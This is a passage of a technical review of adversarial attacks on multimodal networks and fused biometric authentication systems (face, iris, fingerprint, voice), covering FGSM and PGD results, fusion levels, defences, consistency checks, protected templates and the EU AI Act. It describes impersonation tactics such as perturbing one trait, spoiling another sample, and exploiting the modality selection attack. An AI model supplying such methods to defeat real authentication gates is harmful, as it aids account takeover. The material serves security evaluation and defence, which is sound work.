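Later work has found the same imbalance in newer networks. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) tested encoders that map several kinds of input into one shared space. All of them did badly on attacked images despite high clean accuracy. One, LanguageBind, failed completely on attacked video, while its accuracy on thermal images fell from 80.0% to 16.2% at a budget of 8/255. A shared space evidently doesn't make all kinds of input equally robust. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in chatbots that accept pictures or sound, where a dominant input can override conflicting evidence from the others.

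Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, report that medical models using both images and text resisted attacks better than models using only one of them. This is compatible with the experiments in which fusion did not help. A clean text report adds to the margin, but whether it adds enough to withstand the attack depends on the network, the task and how much the attacker can change the image.

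Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, tried to use the imbalance for both attack and defence. They changed the encoders' features instead of the original inputs, so their attack budgets can't be converted to brightness steps. They estimated each modality's vulnerability by multiplying the length of its gradient by the size of its features, then shifted more of the attack budget to the most vulnerable one. On an undefended sentiment network, this lowered accuracy under attack only slightly, from 22.9% to 21.7%.

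Their defence combines FGSM training with a penalty on the gradients of all modalities. On the same sentiment task, it raised accuracy under a stronger PGD attack from 55.8% to 68.5% for one version of the training. On AVMNIST, a dataset of images and sound, the best accuracy under PGD was still only 11.1%, up from 0.4%.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the sentiment network only on attacks against video, its most vulnerable input, three of the four training methods produced a less robust network than training on attacks against every input. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an earlier finding that adversarial training on one input can make a network more vulnerable to attacks on the others, and reports that the proposed remedy is to train on several inputs at once. It also describes MMCert as the first defence for multimodal networks with a mathematical guarantee, obtained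 by extending randomised smoothing to several inputs.

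## Gradient-sign attacks on fused biometric systems, 2024 to 2026

Other biometric modalities besides faces are also vulnerable to gradient attacks. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) attacked a network that checks a speaker's identity, and *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems* (2019) did the same for irises. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes similar attacks on fingerprints and handwritten signatures. An attacker can therefore choose which modalities of a fused system to attack. Two studies published in 2024, apparently the only direct tests so far, used FGSM to test this. One found a fusion level at which most attacks failed, while the other found that attacking one of three traits could reduce accuracy almost to zero.

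### FGSM at three fusion levels

In *Enhancing Security In Multimodal Biometric Fusion*, Alghamdi, Jarraya and Kateb (2024) looked for the safest level at which to combine a behavioural trait, such as gait or a signature, with a biological one, such as the face or iris. They attacked three fusion levels with FGSM at several perturbation sizes and measured accuracy, precision, recall and attack success rate.

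Input fusion was the most secure. Averaged over the attack settings, FGSM succeeded 16.62% of the time on DenseNet201, a general-purpose image network, and 32.30% on ArcFace. Guo and colleagues, apparently summarising this study, describe score and decision fusion as less secure and add that the best choice depends on context.

The result is surprising given the experiments on other multimodal networks. When Yang, Lin and colleagues altered one frame of a video, the network that joined the frames at the input did far worse than the one that processed them separately. Late fusion had an advantage there because most of the frames were clean. It loses that advantage if an attacker alters every modality, because no clean scores remain. The two findings are therefore compatible if Alghamdi and colleagues attacked all the modalities together. Attacking each modality alone at every fusion level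 would show whether input fusion is also safer against an attacker who controls only one modality.

A network trained with ArcFace normally serves as a matcher, but a designer can also keep its last layer and use it as a classifier that picks one of the enrolled people. FGSM can then attack the ordinary classification loss. Accuracy, precision and recall are the usual measures for a classifier, which suggests that Alghamdi and colleagues kept the last layer. In that case, 32.30% is the share of attacked samples that the network assigned to the wrong person. It is not comparable with the 35.30% dodging rate of FGSM against ArcFace in *AdvFaces*, which depends on a match threshold.

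### Other reasons for a low success rate

FGSM may have failed more often against input fusion because the fused network is robust or because the attack was weak. Several checks could distinguish between these explanations.

A very confident classifier can leave FGSM with almost no gradient to follow. For example, if a picture is 30 degrees from its own ArcFace centre and 60 degrees from a single rival, a classifier with a scale of 64 and no margin gives the rival a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1. Depending on how the software calculates the loss, the gradient then becomes zero or loses some of its terms, and FGSM returns a picture that is unchanged or badly aimed. The test would count that picture as having withstood the attack. A tester can check for this by counting zero gradients and repeating the attack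 on the difference between the two highest raw scores, which does not flatten out when the classifier is confident. If the success rate then rises sharply, the original result came from weak gradients.

A gradient that is accurate at the original sample can also be misleading a full step away. In RobFR, one-step tests overstated the robustness of some face networks more than others, and they may do the same for fusion levels. Running PGD from several random starts at each level would test this. The ranking of fusion levels is believable if input fusion still has the lowest attack success rate and the attack almost always succeeds at every level once the perturbation budget is large enough.

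An average over budgets can hide a reversal. The following success rates are invented.

| Budget | Input fusion | Score fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 15% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 10% |
| 64/255 | 25% | 78% |
| Average | 20% | 30% |

Input fusion has the lower average attack success rate, although score fusion is safer at the only two budgets an attacker might be able to hide. Testing more small budgets would lower both averages without making either system safer. Reporting a separate success rate for each budget avoids this problem, as does reporting the median budget, which RobFR uses.

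Differences in clean accuracy can also change the ranking. Suppose system A classifies 90% of clean samples correctly and 75% of attacked ones, while system B drops from 99% to 80%. If every error under attack counts as a successful attack, the success rate is 25% on A and 20% on B, so B looks safer. But A looks safer if only samples that the system classified correctly before the attack count, because the rates are then 15/90 = 16.7% on A and 19/99 = 19.2% on B, assuming the attack corrects no errors. Testing every fusion level on the same samples, all of which every system classifies correctly when clean, would remove this ambiguity.

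The attack also changes with the fusion level. With input fusion, one backward pass gives the gradients for every modality. With decision fusion, the final accept-or-reject step has no useful gradient, so the tester has to attack each matcher separately. With score fusion, the attack depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose an impostor's face scores 0.10, his iris scores 0.05, and the system accepts him if the lower score reaches 0.35. Only the iris affects the lower score at first, so FGSM changes only the iris image. Even if the iris score rises to 0.90, the face score is still 0.10, and the system rejects him. An iterative attack would switch to the face as soon as the iris score passed 0.10.

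This last flaw would make score fusion look safer than it is, so it can't explain why input fusion did best. Weak gradients or a sharply curved loss in the input-fusion network could explain it, and so could a difference in clean accuracy or the use of an average. The study is good evidence that input fusion was harder to defeat with FGSM in those networks. Before recommending input fusion for a real gate, one would want to see the same ranking under PGD.

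### One trait out of three

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability for multi‐biometric authentication system*, Lee, Yoon and Choi (2024) built a system that combines fingerprint, palmprint and iris images using score-level and feature-level fusion. The images came from CASIA-BIT, a source of biometric data from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers attacked the traits singly and in combination, using FGSM with *ε* from 0 to 0.5. The table gives the results for single traits at *ε* = 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is the best.

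| Trait attacked | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Fingerprint | 0.731 | 0.741 |
| Palmprint | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Iris | 0.003 | 0.000 |

When only the iris was attacked, the system was right 0.3% of the time, even though the fingerprint and palmprint were clean. If it was identifying people from a pool of several hundred, that is about as accurate as guessing. If it was verifying claimed identities, with equal numbers of genuine users and impostors, guessing would have been right half the time, and the attack reversed nearly every decision. In either case, the system would almost certainly have done better by ignoring the iris.

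However, the budget of 0.5 is very large. The scale is far more likely to run from 0 to 1 than from 0 to 255, where 0.5 would be half a brightness step and would often disappear when the picture was saved as an ordinary digital image. On the 0 to 1 scale, 0.5 is about 128 brightness steps, and the attacker could replace the whole picture with uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out for another defence. On a scale from −1 to 1, it would still be about 64 steps. Anyone looking at the picture would see either change at once.

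The budget, *ε*, is useful as a stand-in for what a person or a detector would notice, and 0.5 is far too large for that. For a hidden attack, the relevant range is up to about 0.03, or 8/255, and an accuracy of 0.003 at *ε* = 0.5 does not show how the system would perform there. An attacker who injects a picture into a phone that nobody is watching may not need to hide the change. But if nothing checks the picture, he also has no reason to keep to a budget, and could inject a copy of the victim's iris if he had one.

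The figures do reveal something about the fusion. Suppose the system identifies people, and each matcher has one point to divide among everyone enrolled. The system multiplies the points by weights *w<sub>P</sub>* for palmprint, *w<sub>I</sub>* for iris and *w<sub>F</sub>* for fingerprint, adds them up, and picks the person with the highest total. If the clean matchers give their whole point to the right person and the attacked one gives its point to somebody else, the attacks on iris and palmprint can both succeed only if

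$$w_I\ge w_P+w_F\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_P\ge w_I+w_F$$

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*w<sub>F</sub>*, so the fingerprint must have no weight. But attacking the fingerprint lowered the system's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so the system can't have combined confident matchers in this way. The clean matchers may often have had low confidence, or the fusion may have let one trait contribute a score or a set of features with no fixed limit. A learned fusion layer without such a limit also let one attacked input overwhelm the clean ones in the networks for kitchen videos.

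### The fingerprint result

Lee and colleagues take the accuracy of 0.731 as a sign that fingerprint data resists adversarial attacks. The fused system may instead have relied very little on the fingerprint, so that even a ruined one did limited harm. It must have used the fingerprint to some extent, because otherwise the attack would have left accuracy at 0.995.

A control test would separate these explanations by replacing each person's fingerprint with a clean one from a stranger and leaving the palmprint and iris unchanged. If accuracy falls to about 0.73, FGSM did as much harm as a wrong fingerprint, and the system withstood the attack because it relied little on the fingerprint. If accuracy falls much further, the system does rely on the fingerprint, and FGSM failed to make it look like someone else's.

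Even that failure would not prove the trait robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. If *ε* is on the 0 to 1 scale, uniform grey is within the budget, and the tester can try it without calculating gradients. If a grey fingerprint gives an accuracy below 0.731, FGSM missed a more harmful change within the budget. The next step would be to run PGD on the fingerprint.

Fingerprint pictures may also be hard to attack with a single large step because they consist mostly of dark ridges and light valleys. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, an FGSM step of 0.5 followed by clipping leaves each dark pixel at 0 or 0.5 and each light pixel at 0.5 or 1. No ridge pixel becomes lighter than a valley pixel, so much of the pattern survives. In a picture with softer contrast, a value of 0.4 can rise to 0.9 while 0.6 falls to 0.1, which reverses their order. Palmprint and iris pictures usually have more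 of these middle greys. Clipping could therefore explain part of the fingerprint's apparent resistance. A tester could check this by measuring how far the pixels of each trait actually moved.

Guo and colleagues suggest that designers could choose and weight modalities by their vulnerability. This is reasonable if the vulnerability comes from the trait and its network. But if the fingerprint resisted attack only because it had little influence, giving it more weight would also give an attacker more to gain from attacking it. Designers have to measure the weights and vulnerabilities together, as in the margin formula for a linear fusion layer.

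They also describe palmprints as more vulnerable than irises, probably from the same experiment, but at *ε* = 0.5 the iris attack did slightly more damage. Both traits failed completely, with accuracies of 0.018 and 0.003, so their order is of no use to a designer. A comparison would need perturbation budgets small enough for the system to keep some of its accuracy.

### Face and voice

Face and voice are convenient to combine because a phone can record both while its owner speaks a short phrase. The combination can be very accurate. Farhadipour, Chapariniya and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Modality Fusion Approaches for Audio-Visual Person Identification and Verification*, compared three fusion strategies on 118 speakers from the VoxCeleb2 test set and reached an EER of 0.62% by joining face features to a voice embedding. *Audio-Visual Person Verification based on Recursive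 Fusion of Joint Cross-Attention* (2024) describes its experiments on VoxCeleb1 as a test of robustness, but "robustness" there seems to mean recognition performance on varied recordings. Nobody appears to have published a gradient-sign attack on a system that verifies people by both face and voice.

The closest published case is *Push-Pull* (2022), which attacked active speaker detection, the task of deciding whether the person on screen is the one talking. Its general form carries over to identity:

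$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\ L\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\;x_v+\delta_v),\,y\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta_a\rVert_p\le\varepsilon_a,\quad \lVert\delta_v\rVert_p\le\varepsilon_v$$

Here *x<sub>a</sub>* is the sound, *x<sub>v</sub>* the video, *F* the network and *y* the right answer. Each input has its own budget, which makes sense because loudness and brightness have no common unit. Setting *ε<sub>v</sub>* to zero gives an attack on the sound alone, and setting *ε<sub>a</sub>* to zero gives one on the video alone. When both budgets are above zero, *Push-Pull* optimises the two changes jointly.

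To attack verification, one would replace *L* with the fused similarity score. If the system simply averages the face cosine and the voice cosine, the joint attack turns out to be nothing new. The fused score and its slopes with respect to the sound are

$$S=\tfrac12\cos\theta_{\text{face}}+\tfrac12\cos\theta_{\text{voice}},\qquad \nabla_{x_a}S=\tfrac12\,\nabla_{x_a}\cos\theta_{\text{voice}}$$

The slopes for the sound don't depend on the face, and taking the sign discards the factor of one half. FGSM on the fused system therefore makes the same changes as FGSM run separately on the face matcher and the voice matcher. The same is true of PGD if it uses the same starting points and step sizes. An attacker could therefore combine two existing single-modality attacks without computing a gradient of the fused score. He would also need a lower score from each matcher than if he attacked only one.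 In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.35, an impersonator who controlled only the face needed a face score of 0.65, but one who can attack both modalities needs only 0.35 from each.

The shortcut fails for cross-attention fusion, which uses the features of each modality to recalculate those of the other. *Audio-Visual Person Verification based on Recursive Fusion of Joint Cross-Attention* uses this kind of fusion. The gradient for the audio then depends on the face, so the attacker has to run both through the whole network. This could make the attack harder to prepare, or it could let a change in one modality distort the features of the other. Testing this would require attacking the face alone, the voice alone and both together, on an averaging system and a cross-attention system built from the same two networks.

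Physical conditions can hinder both the face and voice parts of a real-world attack. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) points out that attackers can't always feed a sound file directly into a speaker verification system and may have to play it through a loudspeaker. The altered sound then has to survive the room and the microphone, just as an altered face has to survive the camera.

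*Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks* tested a different pair of traits, the face and the movement of picking up a phone. It compared feature-level and score-level fusion under four attacks that replaced one or both traits with synthetic data. These attacks are closer to those in the older spoofing studies than to FGSM, because the attacker supplies a new sample instead of slightly changing his own.

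### A deepfake detector under FGSM

A deployed system would often check whether a face or voice is genuine before comparing it with a template. In *A Comprehensive Risk Analysis Method for Adversarial Attacks on Biometric Authentication Systems*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier studies for concentrating on isolated modules, such as the liveness detector or the identity matcher. Even so, a test of one such module is useful for systems that combine sound and video. Waseem, Shabbir and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Sensors-Driven Multimodal Deepfake Detection*, where their network classifies clips as real or fake but does not identify the speaker.

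The table gives accuracy under FGSM attacks at four perturbation budgets for the fused network, which uses both sound and video, and for networks that use sound or video alone.

| ε | Both | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 95.1% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.05 | 92.3% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| 0.10 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| 0.20 | 81.4% | 64.2% | 68.5% |

FGSM gives an upper bound on robustness, not a lower bound as Waseem and colleagues describe. The fused network was 92.3% accurate under FGSM at *ε* = 0.05, so its accuracy under the worst attack within that budget can be no higher. That is a drop of at least 4.4 percentage points, and accuracy could fall to zero. Waseem and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack.

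The slow decline suggests that a stronger attack would do much more. The video network takes 40 grey frames of 112 × 112 pixels, or 501,760 values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 brightness steps. That is more than BIM typically needed to defeat any undefended face network in RobFR, yet it lowered the video network's accuracy by only 2.8 points. At 0.20, or 51 steps, the network was still right 64.2% of the time. A white-box attacker knows the right answer and tries to reverse it, so a successful attack should push a real-or-fake detector's accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing. The network was not trained to resist attacks, so a weak attack is a likelier explanation than a robust network.

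The comparison between the columns is also unreliable. The fused network's test clips came from a set of 921 real and 921 fake pairs, in which each fake combined a video with sound from another source. The sound network's results come from a separate collection of real and synthetic speech. The fused network could therefore use mismatches between lips and sound, which were not part of the sound network's task. Some of the reported counts are also impossible. The paper reports that the video network correctly classified 1,212 real and 1,248 fake samples, a total of 2,460, out of only 1,378 samples.

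Waseem and colleagues attribute the fused network's higher accuracy to the attacker's need to fool both modalities at once. They do not specify whether their attack on it changed the sound, the video or both, and their own fusion formula gives a reason to doubt the explanation. Before the final layers, the network computes

$$z=g_a\,A_{a\to v}+g_v\,A_{v\to a}$$

*A<sub>a→v</sub>* is a weighted combination of video features, and *A<sub>v→a</sub>* is a weighted combination of sound features. The gates *g<sub>a</sub>* and *g<sub>v</sub>* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the sound and the video, respectively, as estimates of their quality. The gate on the sound features, *g<sub>v</sub>*, therefore depends on the video. An attacker who changes only the video can alter the video features directly and can also try to push *g<sub>v</sub>* towards zero, which would remove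 the clean sound features from *z*.

It is not yet known whether a small change to the video can close that gate. Running PGD on the video alone, with gradients computed through the gates, would answer this. If accuracy fell as far as it does when the attack changes both inputs, the clean sound would provide no protection.

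## Tested and untested defences for fused biometric systems

Designers of fused biometric systems have very few tested defences to choose from. Lee and colleagues noted in 2024 that there had been little active research on attacks and defences for the separate traits in such systems, and the gap remains. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and three of the wider web covered defences, adversarial training, attack detection and consistency checks in systems that fuse face, iris, fingerprint or voice. They found two studies that tried a defence against adversarial attacks, and none for systems that use iris, fingerprint or palmprint. Both studies concern face and voice, so researchers have attacked systems that verify people by those two traits. The searches didn't cover PubMed, so they may have missed some work.

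### A delivery robot and a thesis

*Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System* (2024) describes a robot that hands over a parcel only if the customer speaks the right code and both face and voice match. Before matching, a transformer reconstructs the face image and voice recording, which is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation.

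The transformer cuts the face image and the voice spectrogram (the strength of each sound frequency over time) into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The vectors pass through 12 shared layers, where each patch can use information from every other patch, whether face or voice. The transformer then turns the vectors back into a face and a spectrogram, and two separate networks compute the face and voice embeddings. The training loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors of the rebuilt face and spectrogram.

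The test used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, with 1,211 people for training and 40 for testing. The table lists the EER under five attacks. FFGSM is FGSM with a random start, and Jitter is a later gradient attack.

| Attack | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.16% | 12.86% |
| BIM | 22.44% | 10.58% |
| PGD | 35.42% | 13.45% |
| FFGSM | 33.44% | 16.33% |
| Jitter | 37.67% | 16.35% |

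The defence helped against every attack, most of all against Jitter and PGD. But at an EER of 13.45%, the system still rejects about one genuine customer in seven and accepts about one impostor in seven. The table has no row for clean samples, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from the attack rather than from the matcher or the rebuilding. The paper describes these as face verification results, so they are not error rates for the robot's full decision, which also needs the voice and the code.

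In the undefended column, PGD raised the EER by 13 points more than BIM, and FFGSM raised it by 13 points more than FGSM. This is odd because the attacks in each pair differ mainly in the random start that PGD and FFGSM use. Either the attacks had different settings, or the gradients at the original picture were poor, as they are when an attack compares a picture with itself.

The paper gives the attacker access to the verification model but doesn't mention access to the transformer. A transformer has ordinary gradients, so an adaptive attacker could backpropagate through it and the verification model together. Until someone tries this, the figures are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

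Rebuilding both traits together also carries a risk. Because the face patches help to rebuild the voice, a change to the face can affect the voice score, which can't happen with separate matchers. A tester could attack the face alone and see whether the voice score moves. A tester could also run the transformer with a stranger's voice. If the face results stayed the same, the voice would be contributing nothing, and the defence would be a face denoiser with unnecessary computation. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a more cautious design from outside biometrics, which cleans each input separately before fusion.

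In the second study, a University of Waterloo master's thesis titled *Multimodal spoofing and adversarial examples countermeasure for speaker verification*, Ramesh (2022) found that verifiers using both voice and video relied heavily on the video, and that attacking both inputs succeeded more often than attacking one. Ramesh then added feature squeezing to a spoofing detector. Feature squeezing runs a network on a sample and on a simplified copy, for instance one with fewer bits per value, and flags the sample if the two outputs differ too much. A combined detector for spoofed and adversarial samples was feasible, but it recognised far fewer genuine samples, which is a serious drawback for a login system because nearly every sample it receives is genuine.

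### Evidence from nearby systems

Active speaker detection also combines face and voice. In *Push-Pull*, adversarial training on BIM examples raised mean average precision by 13.17 points under BIM, 9.96 under the momentum method and 12.22 under PGD. All four versions of an extra training loss on the interaction between sound and picture did better than adversarial training. Nobody seems to have tried that loss on identity verification. It may not work as well there, because a verifier has to separate thousands of people, while a speaker detector chooses between only two answers.

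*Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) tested filters on systems that find the same person in pictures from different cameras, including a model that combines several kinds of picture. The attack remained effective against JPEG compression at quality 60 and against randomisation. This task differs from verification, but these results give no reason to expect that fusion makes filters more effective.

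Defences for single traits have been studied more than defences for fused systems. *ABRobOcular* tests defences for recognition from the eye region against FGSM, BIM, the momentum method, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. *Adversarial2Adversarial Defending against Adversarial Fingerprint Attacks without Clean Images* trains a denoiser for a fingerprint liveness detector using only noisy images. A designer could put such a defence in front of each matcher in a fused system. But Jain and colleagues warn that defences generalise poorly to kinds of perturbation they were not trained on, and the attacker can choose whichever trait has the weakest defence.

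### What links a face to a fingerprint

The odd-one-out detector of Yang, Lin and colleagues worked best when all its inputs showed the same objects. Lee, Molloy and colleagues (2021), in the IBM patent application *Using multimodal model consistency to detect adversarial attacks*, likewise assume that the same data is available in several forms, such as the sound and pictures of a video. If the picture shows a dog and the sound is a car horn, the system can detect that something is wrong without any other information about the scene.

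A face and a fingerprint have no common content, so a system cannot infer from a fingerprint which face to expect. The main link between them is the enrolment record, which assigns both to the same account.

Face and voice are a partial exception. Lip movements follow the words, and *Multi-Level Liveness Verification for Face-Voice Biometric Authentication* uses this relation to catch replayed recordings. A person's identity also links face and voice, though more weakly, through age, sex and head shape. *Learnable PINs* (2018) placed faces and voices in a shared space and could match them for people absent from its training data, and *Voice-Face Homogeneity Tells Deepfake* (2022) uses the link to detect fake videos. How strongly a person's traits correlate at the biological level is still an open question, listed in *Some Research Problems in Biometrics* (2019).

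Even a perfect test of whether a face and a voice belong together would miss a typical gradient-sign impersonation, because the attacker perturbs a picture of his own face and speaks in his own voice. The test would flag the attack only if the perturbation also made the test's own network treat the face as the victim's and the attacker's voice didn't fit that face. The test is much better suited to detecting a deepfake that puts the victim's face on the attacker's speech.

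### Comparing each trait with the claimed person

A consistency check for biometrics therefore has to compare each trait with the claimed person's record, and then compare the results. The raw scores can't be compared directly, because different matchers use different scales. The simplest version checks only whether each trait matches.

| Situation | Face | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine user, good samples | Match | Match |
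| Genuine user, poor iris picture | Match | No match |
| Genuine user, poor face picture | No match | Match |
| Ordinary impostor | No match | No match |
| Impersonator, face attacked | Match | No match |
| Impersonator, both attacked | Match | Match |
| Dodger, face attacked | No match | Match |
| Dodger, both attacked | No match | No match |

Every attack in the table gives the same result as some innocent attempt. When the attacker controls both traits, the check has nothing to detect, because an impersonator looks like a genuine user and a dodger looks like a stranger. When he controls one trait, the check can detect a disagreement but can't distinguish an attack from a bad picture. The same problem occurs in spoofing. An entry in the Encyclopedia of Biometrics describes an intruder who shows his own face with a replica of the victim's fingerprint, and whom the system must detect and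 reject.

With two traits, a gate that rejects every disagreement turns an OR rule into an AND rule, because the system then accepts only attempts in which both traits match. The gate is more useful if the system responds to a disagreement in another way, such as by taking a new picture or calling a guard.

Those responses would be frequent. At the gate described earlier, with an FNMR of 1% for the face and 2% for the iris, exactly one trait fails in 2.96% of genuine attempts. If one attempt in a thousand were a single-source impersonation, the guard would see about 30 genuine users for every attacker.

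Poor samples can make face and voice disagree far more often in genuine attempts. *Noise-tolerant Audio-visual Online Person Verification using an Attention-based Neural Network Fusion* (2018) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 8.03% for face. For voice, the EER was 14.50% with the longer of two clip lengths and 41.27% with the shorter. If errors in the two traits were independent and each matcher used its EER threshold, face and voice would disagree in about 20% of genuine attempts with the longer clips and 43% with the shorter ones.

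An impersonator can exploit the natural remedy, which is to ignore a disagreement when one sample is poor. He perturbs the face and then squints at the iris camera to spoil that sample. Wang and colleagues describe a related method, the modality selection attack, which Murakami and colleagues identified. Some likelihood-ratio systems treat a missing trait as neutral evidence so that an injured user can still log in. An impostor can then present only the traits that count in his favour. In the earlier example, the forger's own face reduced his likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 10, so withholding it would keep the ratio at 1,000.

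Requiring a minimum score for each trait as well as a minimum average is a compromise between averaging and AND. Suppose the gate requires an average of 0.35 and at least 0.20 from each trait. An impersonator whose own iris scores 0.05 fails however high his face score is. A genuine user with a face score of 0.70 and a blurred iris at 0.25 still gets in, although AND with a threshold of 0.35 for each trait would reject him. The designer can choose the minimum from ordinary impostor scores. If 5% of impostors reach 0.20 on the iris, about 5% of impersonators who control only the face will get past the minimum. This follows arithmetically if the iris matcher is separate, but nobody appears to have tested it under a gradient attack.

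The check also needs a separate score for each trait, which input fusion doesn't produce. Alghamdi and colleagues found input fusion the hardest to defeat with FGSM, but a designer who chose it on their advice would have to run separate matchers alongside the fused network to use this kind of check.

Dodging is harder to catch on a watchlist, where nobody claims an identity. The system has to compare each passer-by with every entry and look for one that matches on the iris but not on the face. With 10,000 entries and an iris false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, an innocent passer-by would match about ten entries on the iris by chance. Nearly all of those entries would fail to match on the face, just as a dodger's own entry would. The check is practical only with a far lower FMR or a short list.

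### Liveness and injection detection

Liveness detection checks whether a sample comes from a live person in front of the sensor. Fused systems need it as much as others do. *Smartphone Multi-modal Biometric Authentication* (2019) tested presentation attacks on systems without it. Every fake matched on a face system and on a system that combines face and voice scores, and 99.8% matched on a system that uses only the eye region.

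Liveness detection is not designed to find perturbations. If an impersonator injects a slightly altered picture of his own live face, the skin, lighting and depth cues remain, so a detector that works correctly should pass it. It may happen to reject some perturbed pictures, but the attacker can also attack the detector directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019) used FGSM and PGD to defeat detectors of fake speech in both white-box and black-box tests. Adding a second modality to the detector does not always help, since Ramesh found that video gave no benefit to an existing voice-spoofing detector.

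Injection detection checks where a sample came from, so it doesn't have to recognise the perturbation. A system can look for virtual cameras and tampered apps, or require the camera to sign each picture cryptographically. If this works, the attacker has to get the pattern through a real camera, which is much harder. Injection detection is therefore a promising protection against the digital attacks measured in most experiments. It doesn't stop physical attacks such as patterned glasses, and it doesn't help if the system accepts uploaded photographs at enrolment.

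An attacker usually has to pass more than one of these checks with the same sample. Park and colleagues built their risk analysis around this dependence between modules. They identify the points where someone could attack an authentication system, simulate attack scenarios that account for the dependence, and define measures of overall risk. Their case study used a real-world face recognition system, so it didn't test fused traits.

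Testing the liveness detector and the matcher separately does not show how often an attack passes both. Suppose that 60% of perturbed faces pass the liveness detector and 50% match the victim. If the two outcomes were independent, 30% would do both. But both networks receive the same pixels, so the outcomes may not be independent, and the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It could be low if the changes that fool the matcher also trigger the detector, or high if both networks respond to similar patterns. A gate with two traits, each with its own detector and matcher, has four such outcomes, so testers should count how often an attack gets through the whole gate.

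### Protected templates and encrypted matching

Cancelable templates protect people whose records leak. Before storing biometric data, the system applies a transformation that should be impossible to reverse, and it can issue a new template if someone steals the old one. *A keyless multimodal-based user authentication scheme using generative adversarial networks* (Tarek, 2025) applies this method to the face and both irises. A generative network produces a code that the system combines with the person's averaged features. On one pair of face and iris datasets, the error rate was 2.03% with feature-level fusion and 0.0297% with decision-level fusion.

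Tarek reports that the method resists pre-image attacks, which look for an input that reproduces a stolen template, and correlation attacks, which compare several templates. Neither starts from a perturbed photograph. Such a photograph is a problem for any cancelable scheme, because the transformation has to keep two samples of the same person similar. In the simplest kind, the system flips the same secret set of bits *k* in both the stored features *a* and the new features *b*, and counts the bits that differ:

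$$d_H(a\oplus k,\;b\oplus k)=d_H(a,b)$$

The system applies the same secret transformation to the attacker's features and the victim's, so if a perturbation has already brought them close together, they remain close afterwards. The attacker doesn't need the stored template to compute the perturbation, since he can use a photograph of the victim as his reference. Converting the features into bits removes the gradient, but he can attack the features just before that step.

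Encrypted matching does not protect against perturbed faces either. In SuperMBA, the login system of Wang and colleagues, the user's device computes the embedding and splits it between two servers. The servers jointly compute its cosine similarity to the stored template and compare the result with the threshold, without either one seeing the embedding or the template. Even if one server cheats, it has only a negligible chance of making the system accept a wrong decision. A login attempt using face, iris and hand takes 6.42 milliseconds. But if the embedding comes from a perturbed face, the servers still compute the score correctly, even though it is for the wrong person.

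Wang and colleagues' threat model explicitly excludes fake samples, adapted inputs and a compromised app, which could submit a stolen embedding. It also doesn't cover the secrecy of the feature extractors. These run on the user's device, so someone who takes the app apart may find the weights needed for a white-box attack.

The design prevents hill climbing on the score by showing the impostor only whether each attempt succeeds and locking the account after a fixed number of attempts. The limit is necessary even with the score hidden. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, for some distance measures, an attacker who knows the threshold and has one accepted input can recover a template from yes-or-no answers alone. However, a white-box attacker who has prepared his picture offline may need only one attempt.

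The servers can also refuse certain combinations of traits without learning which ones the user presented. If the policy allows face alone, an attacker needs only a perturbed face. Refusing face alone forces the attacker to present a second trait, but it also shuts out users who can present only their face.

### Standards and law

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the main international standard for testing liveness detection, covers presentation attacks and defines how to report the share of fakes a detector misses and the share of genuine samples it wrongly flags. Testers can use the European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 to assess whether a system detects injection attacks. Neither document appears to require a white-box gradient attack at a stated budget, so a system could pass both tests without anyone running PGD on its matchers.

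Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. The article sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate and prescribes no particular defence.

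These duties have not yet started. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amending law had moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The list includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that someone is who he claims to be. Unless another part of the Act applies, Article 15 therefore does not require a gate that checks a visitor's face and iris against his own record to resist adversarial examples.
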